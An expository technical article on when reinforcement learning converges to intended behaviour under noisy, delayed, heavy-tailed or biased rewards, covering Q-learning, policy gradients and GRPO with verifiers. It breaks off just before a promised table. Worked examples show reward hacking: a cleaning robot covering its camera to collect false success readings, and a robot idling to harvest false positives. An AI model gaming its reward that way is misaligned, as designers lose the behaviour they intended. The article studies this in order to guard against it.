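# When Reinforcement Learning Converges to the Intended Behaviour: Guarantees under Noisy, Delayed, Sparse and Hackable Rewards

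## What a convergence guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to improve the reasoning of large language models. Many theorems show that certain algorithms, given enough experience, find behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

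Those theorems concern whatever number the learner receives as its reward. A designer who wants a clean room or a correct proof has to turn that goal into a signal through a sensor, a human rater or a checking program, and the signal may be noisy, late, rare or wrong. We therefore distinguish the intended reward, r*, from the observed reward, r̃. The intended reward expresses what the designer wants, and the learner usually cannot see it. The observed reward is the number the learner receives and optimises.

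For example, a cleaning robot has three actions: clean the room, which truly succeeds with probability 0.8; clean half the room, which succeeds with probability 0.5; and cover its own camera, which never succeeds. The intended reward r* is 1 for a true success and 0 otherwise, so the actions' average intended rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The observed reward r̃ comes from the camera. As long as the camera reads correctly, r̃ equals r*, and any sound algorithm ends up cleaning the room.

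### States, values and the Bellman equation

Most tasks take more than one step, and an action now changes what is possible later. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. The version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has S states (the situations the learner can be in), A actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The robot example is the special case with one state and one step.

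The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which can never exceed 1/(1−γ). That quantity, the effective horizon, is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter: 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. A Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. At least one policy is best from every state at once, and its Q-values, here Q_opt, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

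Q_opt(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q_opt(s′,a′) ]

where the expectation E runs over the next state s′. In words, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next. Anyone who knows Q_opt can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

The equation is solvable because its right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different tables of Q-values brings them closer together. Suppose the tables differ by at most D in any entry. The reward r(s,a) appears in both results and cancels. The two maxima over a′ differ by at most D, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γD. The solution is unique because two solutions a distance D apart would need D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0. Value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly, so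 after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the starting error. With γ = 0.99 and a starting error of 100, about 690 rounds bring every entry to within 0.1 of the solution.

Because the reward cancels, the argument works for any reward function. With r̃ in place of r, value iteration converges just as fast, but to a different table. The argument does need discounting. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, study learners that maximise average reward over an unlimited run, where γ is effectively 1. In that setting the operator is no longer a contraction in any norm, so they have to assume a weaker kind of contraction that ignores constant shifts in the table.

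### Learning from samples

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which a learner rarely has. Q-learning makes do with samples. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the learner moves one entry of its table part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s,a) ← (1−η) · Q(s,a) + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The step size η sets how far each update moves. The bracketed term estimates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from one sample, so any single update may move in the wrong direction. The convergence proof depends on these sampling errors averaging out.

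Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the parameters θ of the policy itself. For a task with a single choice of output o, the expected reward is the sum of π(o)·r(o) over all outputs. The gradient of π(o) equals π(o) times the gradient of log π(o), so

gradient of expected reward = E[ r(o) · ∇ log π(o) ]

and the learner can estimate this by sampling outputs and weighting each one's log-probability gradient by its reward. Subtracting a constant baseline from r(o) leaves the expectation unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so ∇ log π(o) averages to zero. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, meaning how much better an output did than expected. If the robot starts out choosing its three actions equally often, its expected reward is 0.43 and the advantages are +0.37 for cleaning the room, +0.07 for half the room and −0.43 for covering the camera.

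Convergence guarantees are harder to obtain for policy gradient methods than for Q-learning. Expected return is generally not a concave function of the policy parameters θ, so gradient ascent could in principle stop short of the global maximum. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that proofs of convergence to the global optimum in finite time began to appear only recently, and that they rely on special structure in the policies and problems they cover.

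### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For language models, the policy is the model itself, and an output is a whole response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or another model acts as a verifier and marks each response 1 or 0. The verifier usually compares a final answer with a known one, runs generated code against tests, or checks simple constraints such as format (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

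The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second model of about the same size as the policy to predict how well a response would do, and used the prediction as the baseline. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), scores them all, and gives each one the advantage

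advantage of response i = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in the response gets the same advantage. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the gradient for one prompt in the form above, as the expected product of the advantage and the summed gradients of the token log-probabilities. GRPO also clips the objective, so that there is no extra gain from moving a token's probability far from its previous value in one update. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy differs from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training.

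Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the verifier accepts a fraction p of the responses to a prompt. Mroueh shows that an accepted response then gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). If 2 responses out of 8 pass, the passing ones get +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If all 8 pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

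Mroueh also proves a convergence result for an idealised GRPO without clipping, in which each round finds the exact optimum of its objective over all possible policies. The odds of acceptance after a round equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(1/(β√(p(1−p)+ε))), where p is the acceptance probability before the round, β is the weight on the KL penalty and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This multiplier always exceeds 1, and under mild assumptions the acceptance probability settles at a fixed point above its starting value, provided it did not start at zero. With β = 1 and a reference policy whose outputs are accepted 25% of the time, the formula gives 77% after one round and levels off near 81%. Real training takes noisy gradient steps on a network that cannot represent every policy, so these figures only indicate the direction of change.

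In this theorem, p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the verifier can accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that because the theorem holds for any binary reward, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Four kinds of promise

"The algorithm converges" can mean several things, and the differences matter once the reward is defective.

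The oldest kind of guarantee is almost-sure convergence, which means that with probability 1 the learner's estimates approach the right values as the number of updates goes to infinity. Q-learning had such a guarantee before anyone could bound how fast it converges; Chen and Nanda date the first finite-time analysis to the early 2000s. Without a rate, the guarantee puts no limit on how long convergence might take. Chen and colleagues add that asymptotic analyses hold the size of the problem fixed while the data grow without bound, which is of limited help when the states vastly outnumber the samples.

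A finite-time error bound limits the error remaining after a stated number of updates, either on average or with probability at least 1−δ. Chi and colleagues present one for Q-learning with a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round. With suitable step sizes, every Q-value is within ε of its true value after on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The designer, however, cares about the policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. If every Q-value is within ε, that action is at most 2ε worse than the best one at each step, so the policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) over the discounted future, which is 200ε when γ = 0.99.

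Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffice for a given accuracy. Each of those Q-learning rounds uses SA samples, so the total is of order SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²). No algorithm can do better in the worst case than SA/((1−γ)³ε²), again up to logarithms. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them reach this limit, but plain Q-learning provably needs more samples by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or about a hundred at γ = 0.99. In both cases, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples needed.

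Cumulative regret measures the expected return lost during learning. For tasks that run in episodes of H steps, it is the best policy's expected return minus that of the learner's policy, summed over K episodes. With S states and A actions, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(SAH³K). Since this grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that PAC and regret bounds guarantee different things, and that neither ensures convergence to an optimal policy. A PAC (probably approximately correct) bound is a form of sample complexity that limits the number of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε below the best. An algorithm can meet that limit and stay ε/2 below the best forever, and many algorithms designed for PAC bounds do, because they stop learning once they find a policy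 within ε. An algorithm with small regret may still make the worst possible choice infinitely often, as long as it does so ever more rarely. The two aims also conflict. To keep expected regret low on every problem, a learner must retry each unpromising action infinitely often in case it has misjudged it, and if the action really is bad, each retry adds to the PAC count. The paper proposes a stricter criterion, Uniform-PAC, which bounds the count for every ε simultaneously with high probability. Uniform-PAC implies convergence to an optimal policy, along with PAC and high-probability regret bounds.

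Each of these guarantees involves a single reward function. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows it in advance, though they note that this assumption is often easy to relax. Dann and colleagues let each reward be a random draw and define the best policy by the mean of the draws. In both cases, "optimal" means optimal for the reward that the learner has. When that reward is r̃, the theorem bounds the shortfall in observed return, and bounding the shortfall in intended return takes a further step.

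### From observed return to intended return

Write V(π; r) for the expected return of policy π when the reward is r, from a fixed starting distribution, with r̃ standing for its mean wherever the observed reward is random. Let π* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̂ the policy that training produced. The designer's loss is V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*). Adding and subtracting the observed returns of both policies gives

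V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*)
= [ V(π*; r*) − V(π*; r̃) ]  (reward error on the best policy)
+ [ V(π*; r̃) − V(π̂; r̃) ]  (optimisation error under the observed reward)
+ [ V(π̂; r̃) − V(π̂; r*) ]  (reward error on the learned policy)

This is exact and needs no assumptions about the rewards or the algorithm. A convergence guarantee bounds only the optimisation error, not either of the reward errors. If the observed return of π̂ is within ε of the highest achievable, it is at most ε below that of π*, because the observed return of π* cannot exceed that maximum.

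Those errors depend on which states and actions each policy visits. Expected return is linear in the visit distribution d(s,a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action, because V(π; r) = Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) / (1−γ). The reward error on the best policy is therefore Σ d(s,a)·(r*(s,a) − r̃(s,a)) / (1−γ), with d taken from π*. It is positive when r̃ gives good behaviour too little reward, as when a verifier rejects correct answers. The reward error on the learned policy has the opposite sign and takes d from π̂, so it is positive when training has led to states and actions where r̃ is too high. A mistake in the reward for a state and action that a policy never visits adds nothing to that policy's error. But π* is fixed before training begins, whereas the algorithm selects π̂ for high observed reward, which favours states and actions where r̃ is too high.

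Now let the robot's camera give a false reading of 1 whenever something covers it, and leave the other readings correct. The observed rewards become 0.8, 0.5 and 1, a perfect optimiser covers the camera, and the identity reads

0.8 = 0 + (−0.2) + 1

The reward is accurate on the best policy, so the first entry is zero. The optimisation error is negative because the learned policy earns more observed reward than π*. The whole loss comes from the false reading on covering the camera, the one action the robot now takes. Switching from cleaning to covering raises observed return and lowers intended return, which makes the reward hackable. A policy-gradient learner that starts from equal probabilities also shifts toward covering the camera from its first step, because the advantages are now +0.03 for cleaning the room and +0.23 for covering the camera. After 1,000 episodes of covering the camera,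 the robot's cumulative regret is 0 by the observed reward and 800 by the intended one.

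## Noise that averages out

A jittery sensor, or a human rater who is generous on some days and harsh on others, makes errors in both directions. The observed reward is r̃ = r* + w, where the error w is zero-mean noise if it averages zero for every state and action, whatever has happened so far. The mean of r̃ then equals r* everywhere, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. The two reward errors in the designer's loss are therefore zero, leaving only the optimisation error. The policy-gradient formula is linear in the reward, so the noise doesn't change the gradient's expected direction either.

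The noise has to average zero for each state and action separately. Suppose a cleaning robot's camera scores the room 0.2 too high whenever the robot cleans half of it and 0.2 too low whenever it cleans all of it. The errors cancel over a batch with equal numbers of each, but cleaning half the room now earns 0.7 instead of 0.5, and cleaning all of it earns 0.6 instead of 0.8. Even with unlimited data, the robot learns to clean only half the room.

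### Splitting the update into contraction and noise

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that Q-learning converges with probability 1 when rewards are random but bounded. *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) soon gave further proofs using stochastic approximation, an older method for solving an equation when every evaluation of it is noisy.

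Let F(Q) be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, applied to the table Q with the true mean rewards. Given the current table, Q-learning's sampled target averages exactly F(Q)(s,a), so the update is

Q(s,a) ← (1−η) · Q(s,a) + η · [ F(Q)(s,a) + e ]

where e has mean zero. It contains the reward noise and also the luck of which next state came up. Q-learning would face the second kind of noise even with a perfect reward, so a noisy reward only enlarges a term that the proof has to handle anyway.

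The error Q − Q_opt then splits into two parts, which Miyamoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Q-value in case of Gaussian rewards*, write out separately:

W ← (1−η) · W + η · e
D ← (1−η) · D + η · [ F(Q) − Q_opt ]

W is a weighted average of past noise, and it goes to zero as positive and negative terms cancel. D contains no fresh noise. F is a contraction with fixed point Q_opt, so the size of each entry of F(Q) − Q_opt is at most γ times the largest error in the table. Each update therefore pulls D towards a value smaller than that largest error.

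However, the largest error in the table includes W, so D cannot settle before the noise does. Tsitsiklis first shows that the table stays bounded, then proves convergence in stages. Suppose that from some moment on every entry is within B of its optimal value. The averaged noise eventually stays below 1% of γB while D drifts down towards γB, so every entry eventually comes within 1.02 · γB of its optimal value. With γ = 0.9, the new bound is 0.918B, and the argument repeats from there. A hundred stages reduce the bound to about 0.02% of B. The proof doesn't limit how long a stage lasts, so it establishes convergence but not a rate.

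Watkins and Dayan had proved convergence differently, using an invented card game. Each card records one experience, with its state, action, reward, next state and step size, and the newest card is on top. To take action a in state s, a player goes down the deck to the first card that matches s and a, and replays it with probability equal to its step size. Otherwise the player moves on to the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial Q-value. The learner's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach Q_opt.

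### What each condition prevents

The proofs require that, for every state and action, the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/n, where n is the number of visits to that state and action, satisfies both conditions.

If the step sizes have a finite sum, the starting guess never stops affecting the estimate. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the weight left on the starting guess is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which tends to one half. In the card game, this weight is the probability of reaching the bottom card.

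If the squares of the step sizes have an infinite sum, the noise may never die out. A constant step size is the common case. When e has standard deviation σ, the variance of W settles at ησ²/(2−η). Suppose the robot's observed reward for each action has a standard deviation of 1, including both the randomness of the task and the camera's noise. With η = 0.1, each estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.23. The gap between cleaning the room and cleaning half of it is 0.3, so if the noise is Gaussian and the robot keeps sampling both actions, it ranks them wrongly about 18% of the time, however long it trains. With η = 0.01, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, but the influence of the initial values takes ten times as long to fade.

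The condition on the squares is sufficient but not always necessary. *Concentration of Contractive Stochastic Approximation* (Chen, Maguluri and Zubeldia, 2023) studies steps proportional to 1/k^z, where 0 < z ≤ 1. If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and does not grow with the estimates, the squared error falls roughly as 1/k^z with high probability. The error therefore still goes to zero when z = 1/2, even though the squares sum to infinity. When the noise does grow with the estimates, the paper's strong probability bounds hold only for z = 1.

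The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often. If a robot tries cleaning half the room and cleaning all of it once each, Gaussian noise makes the half clean look better about 42% of the time. If the robot then stops trying the full clean, it never discovers its mistake. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. Tsitsiklis showed that the choice of action may depend on everything seen so far, but not on future noise. This matters because real learners use their current estimates to decide what to try. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) covers one such learner, which mixes uniformly random choices with choices that favour high Q-values. It needs on the order of 1/ξ² samples to reach an expected error of ξ, and the paper's condition on exploration is necessary even for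 convergence without a guaranteed rate.

The noise must have finite variance, but the rewards can be unbounded. Tsitsiklis had already allowed unbounded rewards with finite variance in 1994, although Miyamoto and colleagues present this as an advance on earlier proofs.

Finally, the result requires a contraction, which can come from discounting or from a task that every policy is certain to finish. Tsitsiklis extends the result to problems such as finding the shortest route, where some policies never finish, as long as those policies have infinite cost and the estimates stay bounded. For learners that maximise average reward without discounting, Chen and Nanda show that the step size must be based on a separate count of visits to each state-action pair. With one shared schedule of 1/k, the algorithm in general converges to none of the correct tables. All of these results also assume a table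 with one entry per state-action pair. Replacing the table with a neural network raises problems that a correct reward does not remove.

### How long the averaging takes

The robot can tell its two useful actions apart once the gap of 0.3 is twice the standard error of the difference. With n samples of each action and a standard deviation of 1, that standard error is √(2/n), so n has to be 8/0.09, or about 89 samples per action. The robot then still has about a 2% chance of ranking them wrongly. With a perfect camera, the only randomness left would be whether each attempt succeeds, and about 18 samples per action would be enough. The camera noise therefore means the robot needs about five times as many samples, but it doesn't change which action is better.

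In longer tasks, errors also pass from one state to another. If the averaged noise stayed at a fixed size c, the recursion for D would allow a further error of up to cγ/(1−γ), which is 99c at γ = 0.99. Step size then matters far more than one would expect from the convergence theorem. For example, if a state's only action leads back to it and gives zero reward, the correct Q-value is 0. Starting from a positive estimate, with γ = 0.99 and steps of 1/n, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.01), so halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many updates. Steps of 1/(1+(1−γ)n) satisfy the same two conditions and halve the initial error after 100 updates.

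Chen and colleagues report that rescaled steps of this kind and suitably chosen constant steps give the same order of sample complexity. A constant step can match the rescaled ones because the target accuracy is fixed in advance. The residual variance is roughly ησ²/2, so halving the error requires a quarter of the step size and about four times as many updates. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) analyses constant steps more directly. Because the target contains a maximum over actions, the error follows a linear rule that changes whenever the set of actions that look best changes. The paper bounds the speed of convergence by the fastest long-run growth that any sequence of these rules can produce.

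The bound on Q-learning's rounds grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000 for the same absolute error. Part of this increase arises because the values themselves can be ten times as large. If the permitted error also grows tenfold, the factor is 100.

Ordinary reward noise accounts for little of this. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that when rewards are bounded or have light tails, learning the transition probabilities is the harder task, and most analyses treat rewards as deterministic. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the value of the next state can vary by up to 100, which is far larger than an error of 1 in the reward.

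### The bias from taking a maximum

Noise with mean zero can still produce estimates that are wrong on average. Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the learner has one sample of each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. Q-learning uses that largest value in its target, so it overestimates the value of the state before this one.

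This is consistent with the convergence proof. The sampled target is unbiased given the current table, but the table contains noise, and the maximum selects entries whose noise happens to be high. The bias therefore belongs to the contraction part of the error and shrinks as the table improves. With 100 samples per action, it is 0.154. If every state had ten such actions with estimates this noisy, the bias would accumulate to 0.154γ/(1−γ), or about 15 at γ = 0.99. With a constant step size, the bias never disappears. At η = 0.1, the fluctuation of 0.23 in each entry keeps the maximum about 0.35 too high.

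The maximum over actions may also explain the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in Q-learning's sample complexity. When each state has only one action, there is nothing to maximise over, and Chen and colleagues report that the corresponding algorithm is close to optimal.

Double Q-learning answers the bias by keeping two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and updating one of them, chosen at random, after each experience. When it updates Q_A, the target is

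r̃ + γ · Q_B(s′, the action with the highest Q_A(s′,·))

Double Q-learning chooses the action with one table, Q_A, and reads its value from the other. If the noise in the two tables is independent, an entry in Q_A that is too high by chance no longer raises the estimate, and the ten worthless actions get an average value of 0, which is correct.

Double Q-learning can underestimate instead, because the first table sometimes picks an inferior action. Suppose the robot has to choose between cleaning the room and cleaning half of it, after one sample of each per table. The better action is worth 0.8. An ordinary maximum gives 1.23 on average, and the double estimate gives 0.68. Each table also learns from only half the data. The overestimate and the underestimate both vanish as the samples accumulate, so double Q-learning converges to the same solution as ordinary Q-learning.

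### Rewards with heavy tails

Some rewards have a well-defined mean but infinite variance, because extreme values turn up too often. Zhuang and Sui give financial prices and network routing times as examples. Analyses usually assume that the mean of |r̃|^(1+ε) is finite for some 0 < ε ≤ 1. Here ε describes the tails, not accuracy. The variance is finite when ε = 1, and smaller values allow heavier tails.

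A plain average of independent samples still converges to the mean, but its guarantees at finite sample sizes are poor. Even with finite variance, an interval that holds with probability 1−δ may need a width of order √(1/(δn)) after n samples, compared with √(log(1/δ)/n) for Gaussian noise. With δ at one in a million and 10,000 samples, these widths are 10 and 0.04, ignoring constants. Algorithms that explore by trying whatever might plausibly be best fail with such wide intervals, because they need δ to shrink as learning goes on. Zhuang and Sui show that UCRL2, a standard algorithm of this type, ends up exploring at random if it uses valid intervals around plain averages.

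Truncation restores the logarithm by replacing any sample above a threshold with zero. The threshold grows with the number of samples n, in proportion to (n/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)). A low threshold cuts off part of the true mean, while a high one lets extreme samples through. At this rate of growth, both errors shrink as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes 4 times as many samples at ε = 1, 8 times at ε = 0.5 and about 2,000 times at ε = 0.1. Another method, median-of-means, averages the samples in separate blocks and takes the median of those averages, so one huge sample can distort only one block. It achieves the same rate, but Q-learning would have to reprocess its whole history at every step to use it.

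The threshold must keep growing for the learner to end up with the intended policy. Deep reinforcement learning programs often clip rewards to a fixed range instead, which can permanently change the mean. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1,000 once in a thousand tries has a mean reward of 1. If rewards are clipped at 5, that mean falls to 0.005, and the learner wrongly prefers an action that always gives 0.5.

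With truncated rewards and a larger bonus for exploration, Zhuang and Sui's version of Q-learning has regret over T steps, in episodes of length H, of order

H²·√(SAT) + H²·(SA)^(ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε))

up to logarithms and the scale of the mean rewards. The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from the heavy tails. When ε is below 1 the second term eventually dominates, so learning the rewards becomes the harder task. Leaving out everything but T, a million steps give a regret of 1,000 at ε = 1, 10,000 at ε = 0.5 and about 285,000 at ε = 0.1.

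No algorithm can do much better. Zhuang and Sui prove a lower bound of order H·(SA)^(ε/(1+ε))·T^(1/(1+ε)), which matches the second term except for one factor of H. In the hard cases, large rewards are rare. For example, with ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 between the actions' means, the best action gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8%, and the others give 25 with probability 0.4%. Nearly every sample is zero whichever action the learner takes, so the few nonzero samples carry all the information, and truncating them too early would destroy it.

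Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, extend the theory to large problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. They prove a lower bound on regret of order dH·K^(1/(1+ε)) + d√(H³K) over K episodes, and their algorithm matches it in the worst case. They also criticise truncation because its error depends on the size of the rewards rather than on their spread. A reward that is always exactly 100 has no noise, yet the truncation bound still grows with its size. Their method fits the rewards with a loss that is quadratic for small deviations and linear for large ones, so its bound shrinks when the noise does. When the rewards have finite variance, its regret is of the same order as for bounded rewards.

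Zhuang and Sui also tested truncation on two small synthetic problems whose noise had infinite variance. Over 30 runs, ordinary Q-learning earned more at first but settled too early on an inferior policy, while the truncated version went on to find better ones. On MountainCar, a standard control task, a deep Q-network with an adaptive threshold also did better than those with fixed clipping or no clipping. These are simple tasks with symmetric noise, and the algorithms had to be given in advance a value of ε for which the moment is finite. Zhuang and Sui think this requirement is probably unavoidable without further assumptions.

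## Random errors that shift the average reward

A verifier that marks each output 1 or 0 cannot make errors that average zero for a given output, because mislabelling a correct output makes the reward too low and mislabelling a wrong one makes it too high. The mean of r̃ therefore differs from r*, and the results for zero-mean noise do not directly apply.

Two rates describe such a verifier. The false positive rate, FP, is the probability that it accepts a wrong output, and the false negative rate, FN, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. The errors are random if these probabilities depend only on whether the output is correct, and not on any other feature that a policy could learn to produce. A wrong output then earns FP on average and a correct one earns 1 − FN, so that

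average observed reward = FP + J · r*, where J = 1 − FN − FP

J is Youden's index, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

Suppose the cleaning robot's camera misses 30% of true successes and reports a success after 20% of failures, and that the 20% rate also applies when the robot covers the camera. J is then 0.5. The average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for cleaning the room and from 0.5 to 0.45 for cleaning half of it, and rises from 0 to 0.2 for covering the camera, so the order stays the same. Subtracting one policy's average observed reward from another's cancels the false positive rate and leaves the intended difference multiplied by J. A policy within ε of the best observed reward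 is therefore within ε/J of the best intended reward.

Halving the gap between the two useful actions, from 0.3 to 0.15, by itself quadruples the number of samples the robot needs to detect it. The readings also vary a little more, so the two-standard-error rule used earlier now requires about 87 samples per action instead of 18.

In longer tasks, the ranking of policies stays the same if all episodes have the same length, because the false positives then add the same amount to every policy's return. The ranking can change if the policy affects when the episode ends. Suppose the camera checks the room once a minute and the task ends when the room is clean. On average, a robot that cleans successfully in the first minute collects 0.7, while one that does nothing for ten minutes collects 0.2 a minute, or 2 in total. The observed reward is now hackable, even though the errors are still random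 and J is still 0.5.

### Correcting the reward with a confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, remove the shift before the learner uses the reward. They start from a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each observed reward for each true reward. The robot's matrix has two rows: a true success gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, and a failure gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The method replaces the readings 1 and 0 with two surrogate rewards, u and v, that solve

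0.7u + 0.3v = 1
0.2u + 0.8v = 0

The solution is u = 1.6 and v = −0.4. The average reward is now 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, so the surrogate is unbiased however often the robot succeeds. In the task that ends when the room is clean, the robot no longer gains by doing nothing. For any two error rates, the surrogate equals (r̃ − FP)/J.

With more than two reward levels, the correction can matter even for a single decision. Suppose the true reward can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the camera's only error is reading 0.5 as 1 in 80% of cases. An action that always earns 0.5 then appears to earn 0.9 on average, which makes it look better than one that earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Inverting the matrix assigns the reading 0.5 a surrogate of −1.5, which restores the first action's average to 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−1.5) = 0.5. The method works whenever the matrix has an inverse, which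 for two levels means J is not zero.

The correction leaves only zero-mean noise, so Wang and colleagues can prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges with probability 1 to the correct Q-values, under the usual step-size conditions.

The correction increases the variance. Dividing by J restores the robot's gap of 0.3 but also doubles the noise, so the robot still needs about 87 samples per action. For a version of Q-learning that collects its samples in phases, Wang and colleagues show that the sample bound grows by a factor of 1/J², which is 4 for the robot and would be 100 at J = 0.1. They also suggest mixing the surrogate with the raw reward, which adds some bias but reduces the variance. In tests on five Atari games, they report that the correction improved PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

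The designer also has to know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by pooling repeated readings for the same state and action, which works only if the true reward there never varies. In the robot's task it does vary, so an average reading of 0.6 could come from the faulty camera and an 80% success rate, or from a perfect camera and a 60% success rate.

### How random errors change GRPO

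In RLVR each episode is a single response, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constant FP cancels. But GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the combined effect for one prompt.

Let b be the probability that the model answers wrongly. The verifier accepts a fraction q = FP + J(1−b) of the responses, and the rewards have standard deviation σ = √(q(1−q)). Subtracting q from the average reward of each kind of response and dividing by σ gives the average advantages:

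correct response: Jb/σ
wrong response: −J(1−b)/σ

In the simplest policy, the only parameter is z, the log-odds of a wrong answer. A small increase in z raises log b at the rate 1−b and lowers log(1−b) at the rate b. Weighting these rates by the advantages and by how often each kind of response occurs gives an average update to z proportional to −(J/σ)·b(1−b). Since b itself changes by b(1−b) per unit of z,

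rate of change of b = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1−b)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. If J is negative, wrong answers take over completely.

False negatives slow the removal of the last mistakes. A verifier with false negatives keeps rejecting some correct responses even when b is close to 0, so σ stays near √(FN(1−FN)) and b falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Without false negatives, rejections become as rare as mistakes, so σ shrinks too. Dividing by σ then strengthens the remaining updates, and b falls in proportion to 1/t². Cutting b tenfold takes ten times as many updates with false negatives and about three times as many without them.

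Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change the rate of learning but not its outcome, and that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the compute needed. But the size of the slowdown depends on the type of error and on how far b has to fall. Solving their equation from b = 0.5 with the robot's error rates shows that b takes about 5 times as many updates to reach 1% as with a perfect verifier, and about 15 times as many to reach 0.1%. If the errors are all false positives, with FP = 0.5 and the same J, the slowdown settles at a factor of about 1.4.

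The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Groups are large and steps are small, so each update is close to its average. Clipping then has no effect to first order.
- The prompt has its own parameters, whereas a real model shares its parameters across all prompts.
- Errors are random, and J keeps the same sign throughout training.
- The model already answers correctly some of the time.
- There is no KL penalty.

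Rad and colleagues also allow for several correct and several wrong methods of answering. The sign of J still determines whether wrong answers die out, but the model ends up using only the correct method that was most likely at the start.

With a KL penalty, random errors affect the final accuracy as well as the rate of learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) adds random flips to Mroueh's idealised analysis, and the multiplier on the reference policy's odds becomes exp(J/(β√(q(1−q)+ε))). The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a strictly lower accuracy. In the earlier example with β = 1, the robot's error rates lower the final accuracy from about 81% to about 48%, however long training continues. The final accuracy is still higher than the reference policy's whenever J is positive, and a weaker penalty reduces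 the loss. With β = 0.25, the final accuracy with errors is about 96%.

### Experiments with random flips

Researchers have tested these predictions by training language models with an accurate checker and flipping some of its verdicts at random. The table gives final accuracy in percent after training with clean and with flipped rewards. MATH and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school ones. The figures for Lv and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

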